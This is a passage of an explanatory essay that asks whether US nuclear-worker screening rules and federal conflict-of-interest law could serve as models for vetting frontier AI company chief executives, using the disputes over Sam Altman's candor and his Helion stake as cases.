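# Nuclear fitness-for-duty and public-office ethics rules as models for AI company leaders

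## Why compare AI company leaders with nuclear workers and public officials?

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives are Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Such a company's central asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The chief executive has a large say in when a new model is ready for release, who may use it before then, how heavily the company guards the weights, and which governments and investors it deals with.

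In other fields, the United States sets personal conditions for people whose mistakes or misconduct could harm the public on a large scale. Workers at nuclear power plants must pass drug tests and background checks before they can enter sensitive areas without an escort. The military screens people who handle nuclear weapons. Senior federal officials must publish their financial interests and stay out of decisions in which they have a personal stake. No US law sets such conditions specifically for people who run frontier AI companies, and some critics think one should.

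The comparison starts from what AI executives have said about their own product. Altman emailed Elon Musk in May 2015 to propose a Manhattan Project for AI, as the journalist Andrew Marantz recounted in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* cites that statement against Altman's later calls for calmer language. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most powerful systems may soon look less like airplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". If the executives mean this, a few private individuals hold a kind of power that the government elsewhere gives only to people it has checked. The nuclear comparison is much weaker for anyone who thinks they exaggerate, although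 Amodei can now also point to a present danger, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### What "integrity" covers

Critics often say that AI leaders need more integrity than other executives. "Integrity" combines three questions that US law handles through different rules.

- Is the person unimpaired? Drink, drugs, exhaustion or illness can ruin the judgment of someone perfectly honest. Fitness-for-duty rules at nuclear plants address this.
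- Is the person trustworthy with access? Someone sober and healthy may still steal, sabotage or lie. Background checks for nuclear workers and continuous screening of people who handle nuclear weapons address this.
- Is the person free of conflicting interests? An honest and healthy official may own shares in a company that stands to gain from the official's decision. Disclosure and recusal rules for public office address this.

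An executive with many undisclosed investments can still pass a drug test. Access also means something different for a chief executive, who has no need to steal model weights because he can order their release or negotiate their sale. His trustworthiness depends largely on how he uses his authority and whether he tells the truth to the people who are supposed to check him.

### The case the critics have made

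In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), which appeared days after OpenAI's board fired Altman, leadership professor Michael Watkins asks readers to think of AI as a potential weapon of mass destruction. He points out that the US military already screens the people who control such weapons. Watkins relies on research into "dark" traits in chief executives: overconfident risk-taking, narcissism, Machiavellianism and abusiveness. He concedes that these traits can help in an ordinary technology firm, where a boss who takes big risks may persuade investors to back an unproven product, and the investors lose their money if it fails. He would bar leaders who make "dark" decisions from working at AI firms.

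Watkins attached an illustrative questionnaire of 40 statements under eight headings, which run from poor impulse control to psychotic disorders. He says that it is "not an actual instrument" and that trained psychologists assess the people who have access to weapons of mass destruction. The questionnaire is therefore weak support for his claim that the first three headings alone would eliminate chief executives with dark personalities. "I am a risk-taker" would flag most company founders, and "I worry a lot about making mistakes" would count against the caution that Watkins wants. The statements touch on impairment and trustworthiness, but none concerns what the person owns.

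Money was a prominent concern in the OpenAI Files, a report that two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published in June 2025. They compiled it from legal complaints, press reports, open letters and social media posts, and much of the material was already public, according to *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025). The groups wrote that the companies leading the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any cognitive task a person can do) must meet "exceptionally high standards". In the announcement of the report, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the Tech Oversight Project's director accused Altman of lying to board members and of self-dealing. The groups also alleged that board members with potential conflicts of interest were overseeing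 OpenAI's restructuring. The remedies in the announcement are mostly corporate: keeping the caps on investors' profits, putting the mission first and setting up robust oversight. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

The New Yorker revived the personal question in April 2026 with a 16,000-word investigation by Marantz and Ronan Farrow, headlined with the question of whether Altman can be trusted. They spoke repeatedly with Altman and with more than a hundred people close to him. Marantz told WNYC Studios that they found no smoking gun, only many episodes that together had convinced colleagues they could not rely on his word. Some are trivial, such as Altman apparently telling people at the office that he was a ping-pong champion, which he says was probably a joke. More seriously, people alleged that he concealed some of his financial interests and deceived board members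 and executives about the safety testing that certain products required. Critics inside OpenAI also described a plan, never carried out, to have the United States, China and Russia bid against one another for AGI. OpenAI says this was one of many ideas it considered for a time.

Altman told the reporters that he is a people pleaser, has had problems with this, and has changed. Farrow thought that the harshest descriptions of Altman, such as "Machiavellian", go too far. The NonZero Newsletter reported that Altman called the article "incendiary" in a blog post after an attack on his house. Farrow and Marantz also found that rivals were spreading a lurid allegation about Altman's private life, but they found no evidence for it. Any body that vetted AI executives would receive similar claims from similar people and would have to work out which were credible.

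In his account of OpenAI's 2023 firing of Sam Altman, Farrow said that people in the industry had not yet decided whether to hold AI executives to normal standards or whether the work "requires people with an elevated level of integrity". Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI board member, had said that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI". The board acted on the higher standard, but Altman was reinstated within a week because employees and investors took his side. His return is therefore weak evidence about whether the higher standard was a good idea.

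None of these critics wrote down a standard, and nobody else appears to have drafted detailed rules for AI executives modeled on those for nuclear workers or public officials. Such rules would have to establish whom they cover, who does the checking, what disqualifies a person and how that person can appeal. ControlAI, an advocacy group, has a licensing plan under which a federal institute could set standards for AI development, including standards on insider threat (the risk that a person with legitimate access will misuse it), but these would apply to developers as organizations.

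### Regulating models and companies instead

One reply to the critics is that the law should limit what a company can do, whoever runs it, rather than focus on its leaders. On this view, no questionnaire or disclosure form can show that any one person is safe to trust with a technology that might kill millions. People and the pressures on them change, and the next chief executive may be worse than the one who passed the screening.

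People who distrust Altman often want outside checks too. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, calls for outside review of Altman's decisions rather than a better-screened chief executive. He asks whether anyone would want Altman deciding alone to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Altman has conceded much of this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI #16* that Altman once answered no when asked whether people could trust him, and after the New Yorker article Altman wrote that the democratic process should remain "more powerful than companies". Platformer contrasts that statement with OpenAI's lobbying, noting that the company opposed California's SB 1047, worked to weaken the EU's AI Act and backed an Illinois bill to limit its own liability.

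In the summer of 2026, the three chief executives each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three want outsiders to test the most capable models before release, and each plan borrows from an existing regulator.

Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test every AI model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of any model that failed. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei does not think regulation alone is enough. He worries that neither companies nor governments can safely be in full charge of AI, and says AI companies need more separation of power than private firms usually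 have.

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private, industry-funded body that regulates stockbrokers and is overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, passing them could become a condition of selling in the United States. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body operating before the end of 2026. His list of practices to encourage includes "vetting key personnel". He does not explain who counts as key or what the vetting would involve, but the phrase is the closest this group of plans comes to a rule about people.

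Altman took the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one of his models. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards and give its technology to the countries and companies that follow them, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The obvious difficulty is enforcement, because inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant but outsiders can barely see into the data centers where companies train AI models. OpenAI's leaders had suggested an IAEA for AI as early as 2023. The standard they proposed then was also for companies, which they wrote should meet "an extremely high standard of acting responsibly", as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*.

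How much these plans would restrain an untrustworthy executive depends on who can stop a release. Anthropic's framework would give the government that power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the framework OpenAI published eight days earlier would not give it to the evaluator. FINRA's record is also discouraging. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labeled no brokerages "restricted" in the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk ones that way, though the firm counted at least 13 that qualified. Critics of all three plans also worry that the biggest companies would end up writing rules that suit them, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

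The chief executives also borrowed selectively from finance and aviation, where regulators check people as well as firms or products. FINRA licenses individual securities professionals, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) mentions, and the FAA certifies both pilots and aircraft. The AI plans adopt the testing but almost entirely omit the licensing of individuals.

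That omission matters because testing depends on honest people inside the company. A pre-release test doesn't control how a company uses a model before release, or stop a plan to sell it to a foreign government. It also doesn't help if an executive tells the board that a product needs no test, which is close to what people alleged about Altman. Amodei has since called for independent evaluators to work inside the companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). That would reduce the problem, but it would not involve vetting executives.

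### Leaving it to boards and existing law

Another objection is that the law already deals with bad executives. A board can dismiss a chief executive for reasons far short of a crime, and its members know him better than a government screener would. Fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put the company's interests before one's own, restrains self-dealing. Securities law punishes executives who mislead investors, and a company that lists its shares, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026, must disclose more. Government vetting would also give officials leverage over companies they dislike. In February 2026 the Pentagon called Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If the same officials had been able to declare Amodei unfit, they might have used that power against the company.

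OpenAI's board tried this in November 2023, when it fired Altman because he was "not consistently candid" with it. About 95 percent of employees then signed a letter demanding his return, Microsoft executives signaled their support, and the board reversed its decision, as Farrow recounts in Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*. Farrow partly blames the directors, many of whom were relatively junior and who, on bad legal advice, never fully explained the firing. A defender of boards can fairly say that more experienced directors might have succeeded in removing him.

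When Caputo wrote *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), OpenAI's board relied on an internal Safety Advisory Group to learn of dangerous models, and the chief executive chose the group's members. Caputo sees this as a flaw that experience would not fix. He proposes that the board ratify the appointments, protect the members from dismissal and pay for their work from a separate fund. He mentions Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, as another attempt to create a counterweight. He also reports that the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita doubts such structures can restrain the profit motive.

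Even a strong board owes its duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, and securities law protects investors. A chief executive who risks public safety to enrich shareholders may violate neither those duties nor securities law. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project argued in 2025 that OpenAI was an exception, because its nonprofit form created "a fiduciary duty to humanity". OpenAI has since become a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit holds a minority stake of about 26 percent. Corporate law is strongest in dealing with conflicts of interest. It also addresses trustworthiness to some extent, when an executive lies to investors or directors. But it has no routine check for impairment. It doesn't require a chief executive to take a drug test or see a doctor, so someone on the board has to notice if he is unfit to make decisions.

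## What do nuclear personnel rules require, and do they reach the top?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear plants in the United States and requires the companies that run them, its licensees, to check their own workers. Part 26 of its regulations covers fitness for duty, meaning whether drugs, alcohol, fatigue or illness impair people who do safety-related work. Section 73.56 covers access authorization, the decision to let someone enter sensitive parts of a plant unescorted or affect the plant electronically. Anyone who wants unescorted access must satisfy both.

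### Drugs, alcohol and fatigue

Part 26 covers people based on their access and duties, regardless of rank. In the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), *FFD program applicability to categories of individuals* requires everyone with unescorted access to a reactor's protected area, whether an accountant or a reactor operator, to be in a drug and alcohol program. The program also covers people who must report to an emergency center during an accident and the staff who run the testing.

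Licensees test people before granting access, at random, when someone's behavior suggests substance abuse, after certain accidents involving human error, and as a follow-up to earlier abuse. eCFR's *Drug and alcohol testing* requires tests for at least marijuana, cocaine, opioids, amphetamines, phencyclidine and alcohol. The number of random tests each year must equal at least 50 percent of the number of people in the program. At that minimum rate, fewer than half of the people face a random test in a given year, because anyone tested returns immediately to the pool and can be picked again. If a licensee spreads independent draws evenly over the year, the chance of avoiding every draw is about e^(-0.5), or 61 percent, so roughly 39 percent of people face at least one test.

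The alcohol limit falls during a shift. Under NRC's *Determining a confirmed positive test result for alcohol* (2008), a confirmed blood alcohol reading of 0.04 percent is positive at any time, 0.03 percent is positive after an hour at work, and 0.02 percent is positive after two. The body clears alcohol steadily, so a low reading in mid-morning suggests the worker's level was higher on arrival. By comparison, most states set the drunk-driving limit at 0.08 percent.

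eCFR's *Sanctions* denies a worker access for at least 14 days after a first positive test and at least five years after a second. Drinking or using illegal drugs inside the protected area brings an immediate ban of at least five years. Cheating on a test or refusing to take one brings a permanent ban. The NRC therefore treats deceiving the tester as much worse than failing the test, which is relevant to AI executives because the main complaint about Altman concerns his candor.

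Few people fail the tests. Draft figures for 2021 in NRC's *Fitness for Duty Program Performance and Trends and Regulatory Updates* (2022) show 733 positives in 63,044 pre-access tests (1.16 percent) and 274 in 45,528 random tests (0.60 percent). Contractors test positive more often than the licensees' own employees. Across all tests in 2020, the rates were 1.09 percent and 0.32 percent, according to draft figures in NRC's *Operating Experience and Status of Regulatory Issues* (2021). NRC's *Program Updates* (2023) lists 264 attempts to cheat in 2022, about 30 percent of all drug-testing violations. These numbers cover only the people the programs caught, so they can't show how many impaired workers went undetected or whether the testing has prevented any accidents.

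eCFR's *Work hours* sets separate limits to manage fatigue: no more than 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days, normally with a 10-hour break between shifts. But these limits apply only to people who operate or maintain important equipment, direct that work on site, guard the plant, or have certain emergency duties. They don't cover an executive who has a badge but none of these duties.

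The NRC also relies on colleagues to notice problems that tests miss. The NRC's *Behavioral observation* (2008) requires trained observers to look for signs of drug use, drinking on duty, or impairment from any cause. Everyone in the program must report concerns about anyone else in it.

### One applicant, step by step

The standard in Section 73.56 is that a person must be "trustworthy and reliable". eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers anyone whose job allows them to harm the plant's safety, security or emergency preparedness by electronic means, on site or remotely. A systems administrator applying to look after the plant's computer networks could therefore be covered even if she would never go near the reactor.

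1. She signs a consent form. She can withdraw her consent later, but that ends her application, and other plants can see that she withdrew.
2. The licensee confirms her identity by checking her Social Security number and, if the results are available, her fingerprints.
3. She explains why past jobs ended and whether those employers would take her back. The licensee questions the employers, going back three years and contacting every one from the most recent year.
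4. The licensee reviews her full credit history, including any signs of fraud.
5. It asks people outside her family and household about her reputation for trustworthiness and reliability.
6. The reviewing official, the person at the licensee who grants, denies or withdraws access, examines her entire criminal record.
7. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist gives her a standardized test for disturbances in personality and signs of mental illness. Most applicants have an interview only if their scores raise concern. She has one regardless, because her job is critical to the plant's security.
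8. The reviewing official weighs all the evidence and decides.

The rule sets no passing score and doesn't list disqualifying crimes or debts. The official may refuse an applicant as soon as something disqualifying turns up, but may not approve her until every check is complete. The applicant also has to pass the drug and alcohol tests and an exam on spotting worrying behavior in others.

To keep her approval, a worker must be reviewed by her supervisor every year and promptly report any arrest or criminal charge. The reviewing official must evaluate the arrest or charge on the day the report arrives. The licensee repeats the credit and criminal checks at least every five years for most people. For network administrators, reactor operators, armed guards and others in critical jobs, it repeats them every three years and adds a new psychological assessment every five.

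If the reviewing official turns her down, she can learn the grounds, submit more information and ask for an "impartial and independent internal management review". She has no access during the review. Every other licensee must also bar her from its protected areas, even with an escort, and from its critical computer systems until she completes the full initial process again.

### The NRC's 2026 proposal

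The NRC proposed to relax parts of this system in June 2026, under an executive order from President Trump to reduce regulatory burdens. NRC (2026) would cut the random testing rate from 50 to 25 percent for most licensee employees. It cites about 35 years of data in which contractors tested positive two to three times as often as employees. Contractors, licensed reactor operators, security staff and supervisors who direct safety-related work would stay at 50 percent, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Licensees could also use saliva instead of urine for any test, which makes cheating harder because the collector can watch the person give the sample. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the changes would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*.

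Licensees must currently tell the NRC within 24 hours about significant fitness-for-duty violations by supervisors. One proposed change would limit this requirement to supervisors who perform safety- or security-significant functions. Other supervisors' violations would appear only in annual reports.

Comments closed on July 27, 2026. The 50 percent rate was still in force in mid-July, but the executive order gave the NRC until November to issue final rules, so the rate may have changed since.

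A separate proposal from May 2026 would let some microreactor operators design their own fitness-for-duty programs. One way to qualify would be to show that no credible operator or maintenance error could cause a radiation dose above 1 rem. Basing the checks on a person on how much harm their mistakes could do would suit AI too. Leaders of companies with the most dangerous models would face strict rules, while the founder of a small start-up might face none.

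### Nuclear weapons and the president

Screening is stricter for nuclear weapons. The Defense Department's personnel reliability program covers people who handle, guard or could launch them. Watkins cited this kind of screening in his argument for vetting AI leaders. Candidates need a background investigation, a review of their medical and personnel records, and an interview with a certifying official, often their commander. Supervisors, colleagues and medical staff continue to monitor them afterward, and the commander can suspend them from nuclear duties even for a new prescription.

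The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program, under 10 CFR Part 712, covers people with access to nuclear explosives or to large quantities of weapons-usable material. Each year they go through a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. The random drug testing rate is 100 percent of the covered workforce a year, according to FindLaw, double the rate at power plants. In *Analysis of Human Reliability Program Data*, Chirayath (2024) writes that the civilian and weapons programs both aim to stop insider threats and to make sure that people with critical access are reliable and physically and mentally suited to it.

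Neither weapons program covers the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. No doctor or investigator has to certify presidents as reliable, and the main conflict-of-interest law also exempts them.

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles for the Air Force, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of the course, told him he had no need to know the answer, and later discharged him.

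The Air Force's practical argument was that if every launch officer could stop to assess the president's mental fitness, an enemy might doubt that the United States would ever retaliate. The Constitution leaves that assessment to voters, to Congress through impeachment, and to the vice president and cabinet under the 25th Amendment. But none of them could realistically act in the few minutes a launch may take, so Hering's question still has no good answer.

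The president is exempt from the checks required of the people who would carry out a nuclear launch order, which weakens the claim that the government checks everyone to whom it gives this kind of power. AI chief executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei can't rely on the same exemption, though, because the president's authority comes from an election and theirs doesn't.

### When do the rules reach a chief executive?

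The nuclear rules in Part 26 and section 73.56 both cover a utility's chief executive if he wants unescorted access to the plant. Part 26 also covers him if the emergency plan requires him to report to an emergency center, and section 73.56 also covers him if his duties let him affect the plant by computer. Otherwise, the rules don't require him to take a drug test, even if he visits the plant with an escort or cuts its maintenance budget from headquarters.

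The NRC went further in March 2026, when it completed its Part 53 rules for a new generation of reactors. At those plants, the fitness-for-duty program also covers people without unescorted access who "make decisions and/or direct actions regarding plant safety and security". Random testing under this program has the same 50 percent rate, according to eCFR. The wording could plausibly cover a chief executive, although the NRC would have to decide whether setting a budget counts as a decision about safety.

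A rule for AI executives would need similar wording. A rule based only on access would cover engineers who can copy model weights or switch off a model's safeguards, but it could miss the chief executive who directs them.

The reviewing official's role is harder for AI companies to copy. At a nuclear plant this person works for the licensee, so an official who reviewed the chief executive would be judging their own boss. The NRC's Part 26 prevents a similar conflict at lower levels by barring supervisors, close coworkers and relatives from assessing a worker's fitness. Independent directors could review an AI chief executive instead, but a decision against a popular one is hard to enforce, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when it fired Sam Altman and he returned within days.

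Section 73.56 also requires licensees to grant access to anyone the NRC itself has certified as suitable. A federal agency could certify AI executives in the same way. Subordinates would then not have to judge their boss, but officials would gain leverage that looks dangerous after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Even with an independent reviewer, most of the checks would reveal little about an executive's judgment or honesty. A founder with a clean record and a large fortune would probably pass the criminal and credit reviews. The psychological test screens for signs of disorder, but a healthy person can still take reckless risks or tell people what they want to hear. An employment check on Altman would show both his firing and his reinstatement. References would probably be the most useful check, but they would leave the reviewing official, like Farrow and Marantz, with many troubling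 accounts and nothing conclusive.

Behavioral observation might add more. Some of Altman's colleagues had doubts about him before the board acted. Nuclear-style rules would have required them to report those doubts to a designated person. If there was reason to question his trustworthiness, the reviewing official would have had to suspend his access during the inquiry. But his colleagues would still have been reporting the person with the most power over their careers, and the staff's support for Altman after his firing suggests that many would have had nothing bad to report.

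A wrong decision would also matter more for an AI founder than for a nuclear technician, who can look for work in another industry after losing access to every nuclear plant. An equivalent ban could remove a founder from every frontier AI company, and an internal management review seems too weak a protection against a mistaken ban. The founder would need a chance to challenge the evidence at a hearing before someone outside the company.

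### Character, candor and the license

The NRC also has rules aimed at management, which come closer to what critics of AI leaders want. Section 182 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the commission require information about "the character of the applicant" for a license. The applicant is usually a company, so the NRC judges its character largely by how its managers behave. In 1980 the commission warned Houston Lighting & Power, which was building two reactors in Texas, that abdicating responsibility for the project, or knowledge of it, could be enough for the company to lose its license. An AI chief executive who deliberately avoided learning about failed safety tests would probably not meet that standard.

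The best-known examination of a nuclear company's integrity followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which partly melted the core of the Unit 2 reactor. Unit 1 was undamaged, but the NRC kept it shut and held hearings on whether its managers were competent and honest enough to run it. During those proceedings, operators were found to have cheated on licensing exams in 1981. Metropolitan Edison, which had run the plant, pleaded guilty in 1984 to a criminal charge over leak testing at Unit 2.

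The hearings also examined whether Herman Dieckamp, president of the parent company, had misled a congressman about how soon anyone at the plant had recognized signs of core damage. A licensing board found that he had not knowingly done so. In May 1985 the commission voted 4 to 1 to let Unit 1 restart, and the reactor was running again that October.

This case is a closer precedent for the dispute over Altman than any drug test or credit check. A public body took evidence under oath about whether an executive had told the truth, and the company could not run its reactor in the meantime. OpenAI's board had no comparable power over Altman's supporters. But the process took six years, a very long time in AI, and the company was then allowed to run its reactor again. A skeptic could conclude that regulators rarely close an expensive plant permanently over doubts about character.

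The NRC can also act against individuals. Its ban on deliberate misconduct, 10 CFR 50.5, applies to licensees' employees, including senior ones, and the NRC can bar offenders from licensed work. As reproduced by CustomsMobile, the rule forbids deliberate misconduct that causes a licensee to break NRC rules, or would have done so if undetected. It also forbids giving the NRC or a licensee information that the person knows to be incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the NRC. Callan (1997), in *Final Rule*, told the commissioners that the agency's staff sought final approval to extend the ban to license applicants. eCFR's *Deliberate misconduct* contains the parallel rule for Part 53 plants.

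A similar rule for AI would fit the allegation that Altman deceived colleagues about which products needed safety testing. It would require proof that he knew his statements were false, so it would not cover an executive who was careless or had come to believe what he said. It would also work only if the law required the testing, since otherwise the lie would conceal no violation.

All these powers over management depend on a license. The NRC could keep Unit 1 shut because running a reactor without permission is illegal, and it can ask about a company's character because the company needs its approval. A frontier AI company needs no federal license to train or release a model. Amodei's plan would let the government block models that fail safety tests. That would give the government some of the same leverage, but Congress would have to add a rule about the people in charge.

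## What would public-office ethics rules ask of an AI chief executive?

Nuclear screening covers a worker's debts but hardly covers investments, which are the main subject of federal ethics law. That law's disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to the head of a private company, but together they address one of the main complaints about Altman, that OpenAI does business with companies he partly owns.

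### Publishing what officials own

The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 requires senior officials to file a public report called OGE Form 278e, named for the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules for the executive branch. According to the office's *Types of Reports and Filing Deadlines*, filers include the president, the vice president, candidates for those offices, most nominees who need Senate approval, and the upper ranks of the civil service and military. They must file because of the position they hold or seek, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing.

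The form's nine parts cover outside positions, assets and income, agreements with past or future employers, large clients, trades, debts and gifts, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278e*. Filers also report much of this for their spouses and dependent children. Nominees file within five days of nomination, and officials file again every May and when they leave office. OGE posts the reports of the most senior appointees online, and anyone can request the others.

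Officials report an asset's value in bands. The lowest bands, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, end at $1,000, $15,000 and $50,000. The highest band for an official's own assets covers anything over $50 million.

The STOCK Act of 2012 added a requirement that officials report each purchase or sale of securities worth more than $1,000 within 30 days of learning of it, and no later than 45 days after the trade.

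### The conflict-of-interest crime

Section 208 of the federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (United States Code, 2009), makes it a crime for executive-branch employees to work on government matters that affect their own finances. It sets out most of what a prosecutor must prove. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years if the violation is willful.

The official must have participated "personally and substantially". Approving a contract counts, as does recommending it or giving advice about it. An official who proposes a deal has therefore participated, even if they leave the room before the vote.

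The work must also concern a "particular matter", such as a contract, an application or a claim. Buying power from one fusion company qualifies. Under OGE's regulations, the term also covers rules aimed at a single industry but not broad policy, so a speech in favor of cheap energy doesn't count.

The conflict-of-interest rule applies only if the official knows of the financial interest and the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on it (Office of Government Ethics, *5 C.F.R. Part 2640*, 2016). The size of the effect doesn't matter, but an effect that depends on a long chain of guesses doesn't count.

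Other people's interests can count as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, any organization where the official is a director or employee, and a prospective employer. Darleen Druyun, an Air Force procurement official, received a nine-month prison sentence in 2004 after she negotiated a job at Boeing while overseeing a deal with the company.

Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone took a bribe or that the government got a bad deal. In a 1961 case about the law's predecessor, the Supreme Court let the government out of a power-plant contract because one of its advisers was also an officer of the bank expected to arrange the financing. The Court wrote that the law was aimed at "conduct that tempts dishonor" as well as dishonor itself.

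An official with a conflict has four ways to deal with it:

- Recusal means staying out of the matter entirely. If that would leave the official unable to do the job, the agency can order a sale instead.
- Divestiture means selling the asset. OGE can issue a certificate that defers the capital gains tax if the official puts the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days.
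- A qualified blind trust hands the assets to an independent trustee, who doesn't tell the official what the trust buys. The official still knows what went in, so those original assets remain a conflict until the trustee sells them.
- A waiver is written permission to act anyway. The official must first disclose the interest to whoever made the appointment, and that person must find it "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the official's integrity. The public can request a copy.

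### Altman and Helion

Helion Energy is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman became its chairman in 2015 and put $375 million into it in 2021, while he was running OpenAI. By late 2025 he owned about a third of the company, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion, according to GeekWire's report on his May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Altman also testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). In 2024, OpenAI signed an agreement that gave it a chance to buy power from Helion later. The companies made a second agreement in March 2026, the month Altman left Helion's board.

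In a letter to Altman dated May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that he had also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would reportedly have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation, and made Altman's stake worth roughly $10 billion on paper. The Journal also reported that some employees avoided a Slack channel about the proposal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

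Altman denies that he did anything improper. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" in the 2024 agreement and did not sign it. He testified that his conflicts were fully disclosed, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Taylor joined the board only after Altman's firing in 2023, so he wasn't a director when Altman first raised Helion. Shivon Zilis, who was a director then, partly supports Altman's account of that period. She said that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had told the board about their Helion investments, though the talks still worried her, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

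If OpenAI were a federal agency and Altman its head, his recusal would have come too late. He said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", but under section 208, asking the board to explore a deal and vouching for it would very likely count as a recommendation. The agreement was a particular matter, he knew about his shares, and a large customer would predictably make them more valuable. Helion's interests would also have counted as his own while he chaired its board. Leaving the board in 2026 ended that conflict but not the one created by his shares. Brockman would have had to recuse himself as well.

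Altman took part in the negotiations for OpenAI's 2024 deal with Reddit while he held a stake in Reddit. He says the board asked him to because he knew the most about the matter, and that it kept the final decision. A federal official in that position would have needed a written waiver in advance. The waiver would have been hard to justify, since Altman's stake was worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public that year.

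Form 278e would have shown Altman's position at Helion and his shares, and a trade report would have revealed the 2021 purchase within 45 days. These disclosures would have helped with the broader complaint, described in press reports cited by the House committee, that directors in 2023 knew too little about Altman's investments to tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. The form would have revealed much less about the size of his stake, because a holding of $1.65 billion falls in the same reporting band as one of $51 million.

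An ethics official would probably have told Altman to sell his Helion stake. He said that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes to securing energy and computing power, so he could hardly have recused himself from every decision that affected an energy supplier. If the $375 million was almost all he had paid for the stake, selling at the late-2025 valuation would have brought a gain of nearly $1.3 billion and a federal tax bill of about $300 million. As a private executive, he couldn't have deferred that tax the way a federal official can. A blind trust wouldn't have helped, because he would have known that it held Helion.

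The dispute has continued since his testimony. On May 12, ten Republican attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asking it to examine OpenAI's filings before the company sold shares to the public. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing". The count of ten comes from the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*; The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported six. The SEC declined to comment.

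The House committee asked for documents and a briefing by May 22, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. That month, the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the ruling doesn't settle whether Altman handled Helion properly.

Investors valued Helion at $15.5 billion in June (Mathur, 2026, *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round*). If Altman kept his shares, they were worth around $4.6 billion at that valuation. In October the Commerce Department proposed giving Helion up to $175 million for a minority stake (EconoTimes, 2026, *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding*). Section 208 does apply to the officials working on that award.

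### What company law requires instead

OpenAI's business is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law is much more forgiving. An executive may have a personal interest in a deal, and may even start it. Under section 144 of the state's corporation law, as amended in March 2025, courts will not award damages or block the deal if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Directors with no stake in the deal approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the important facts.
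- Shareholders with no stake in the deal approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
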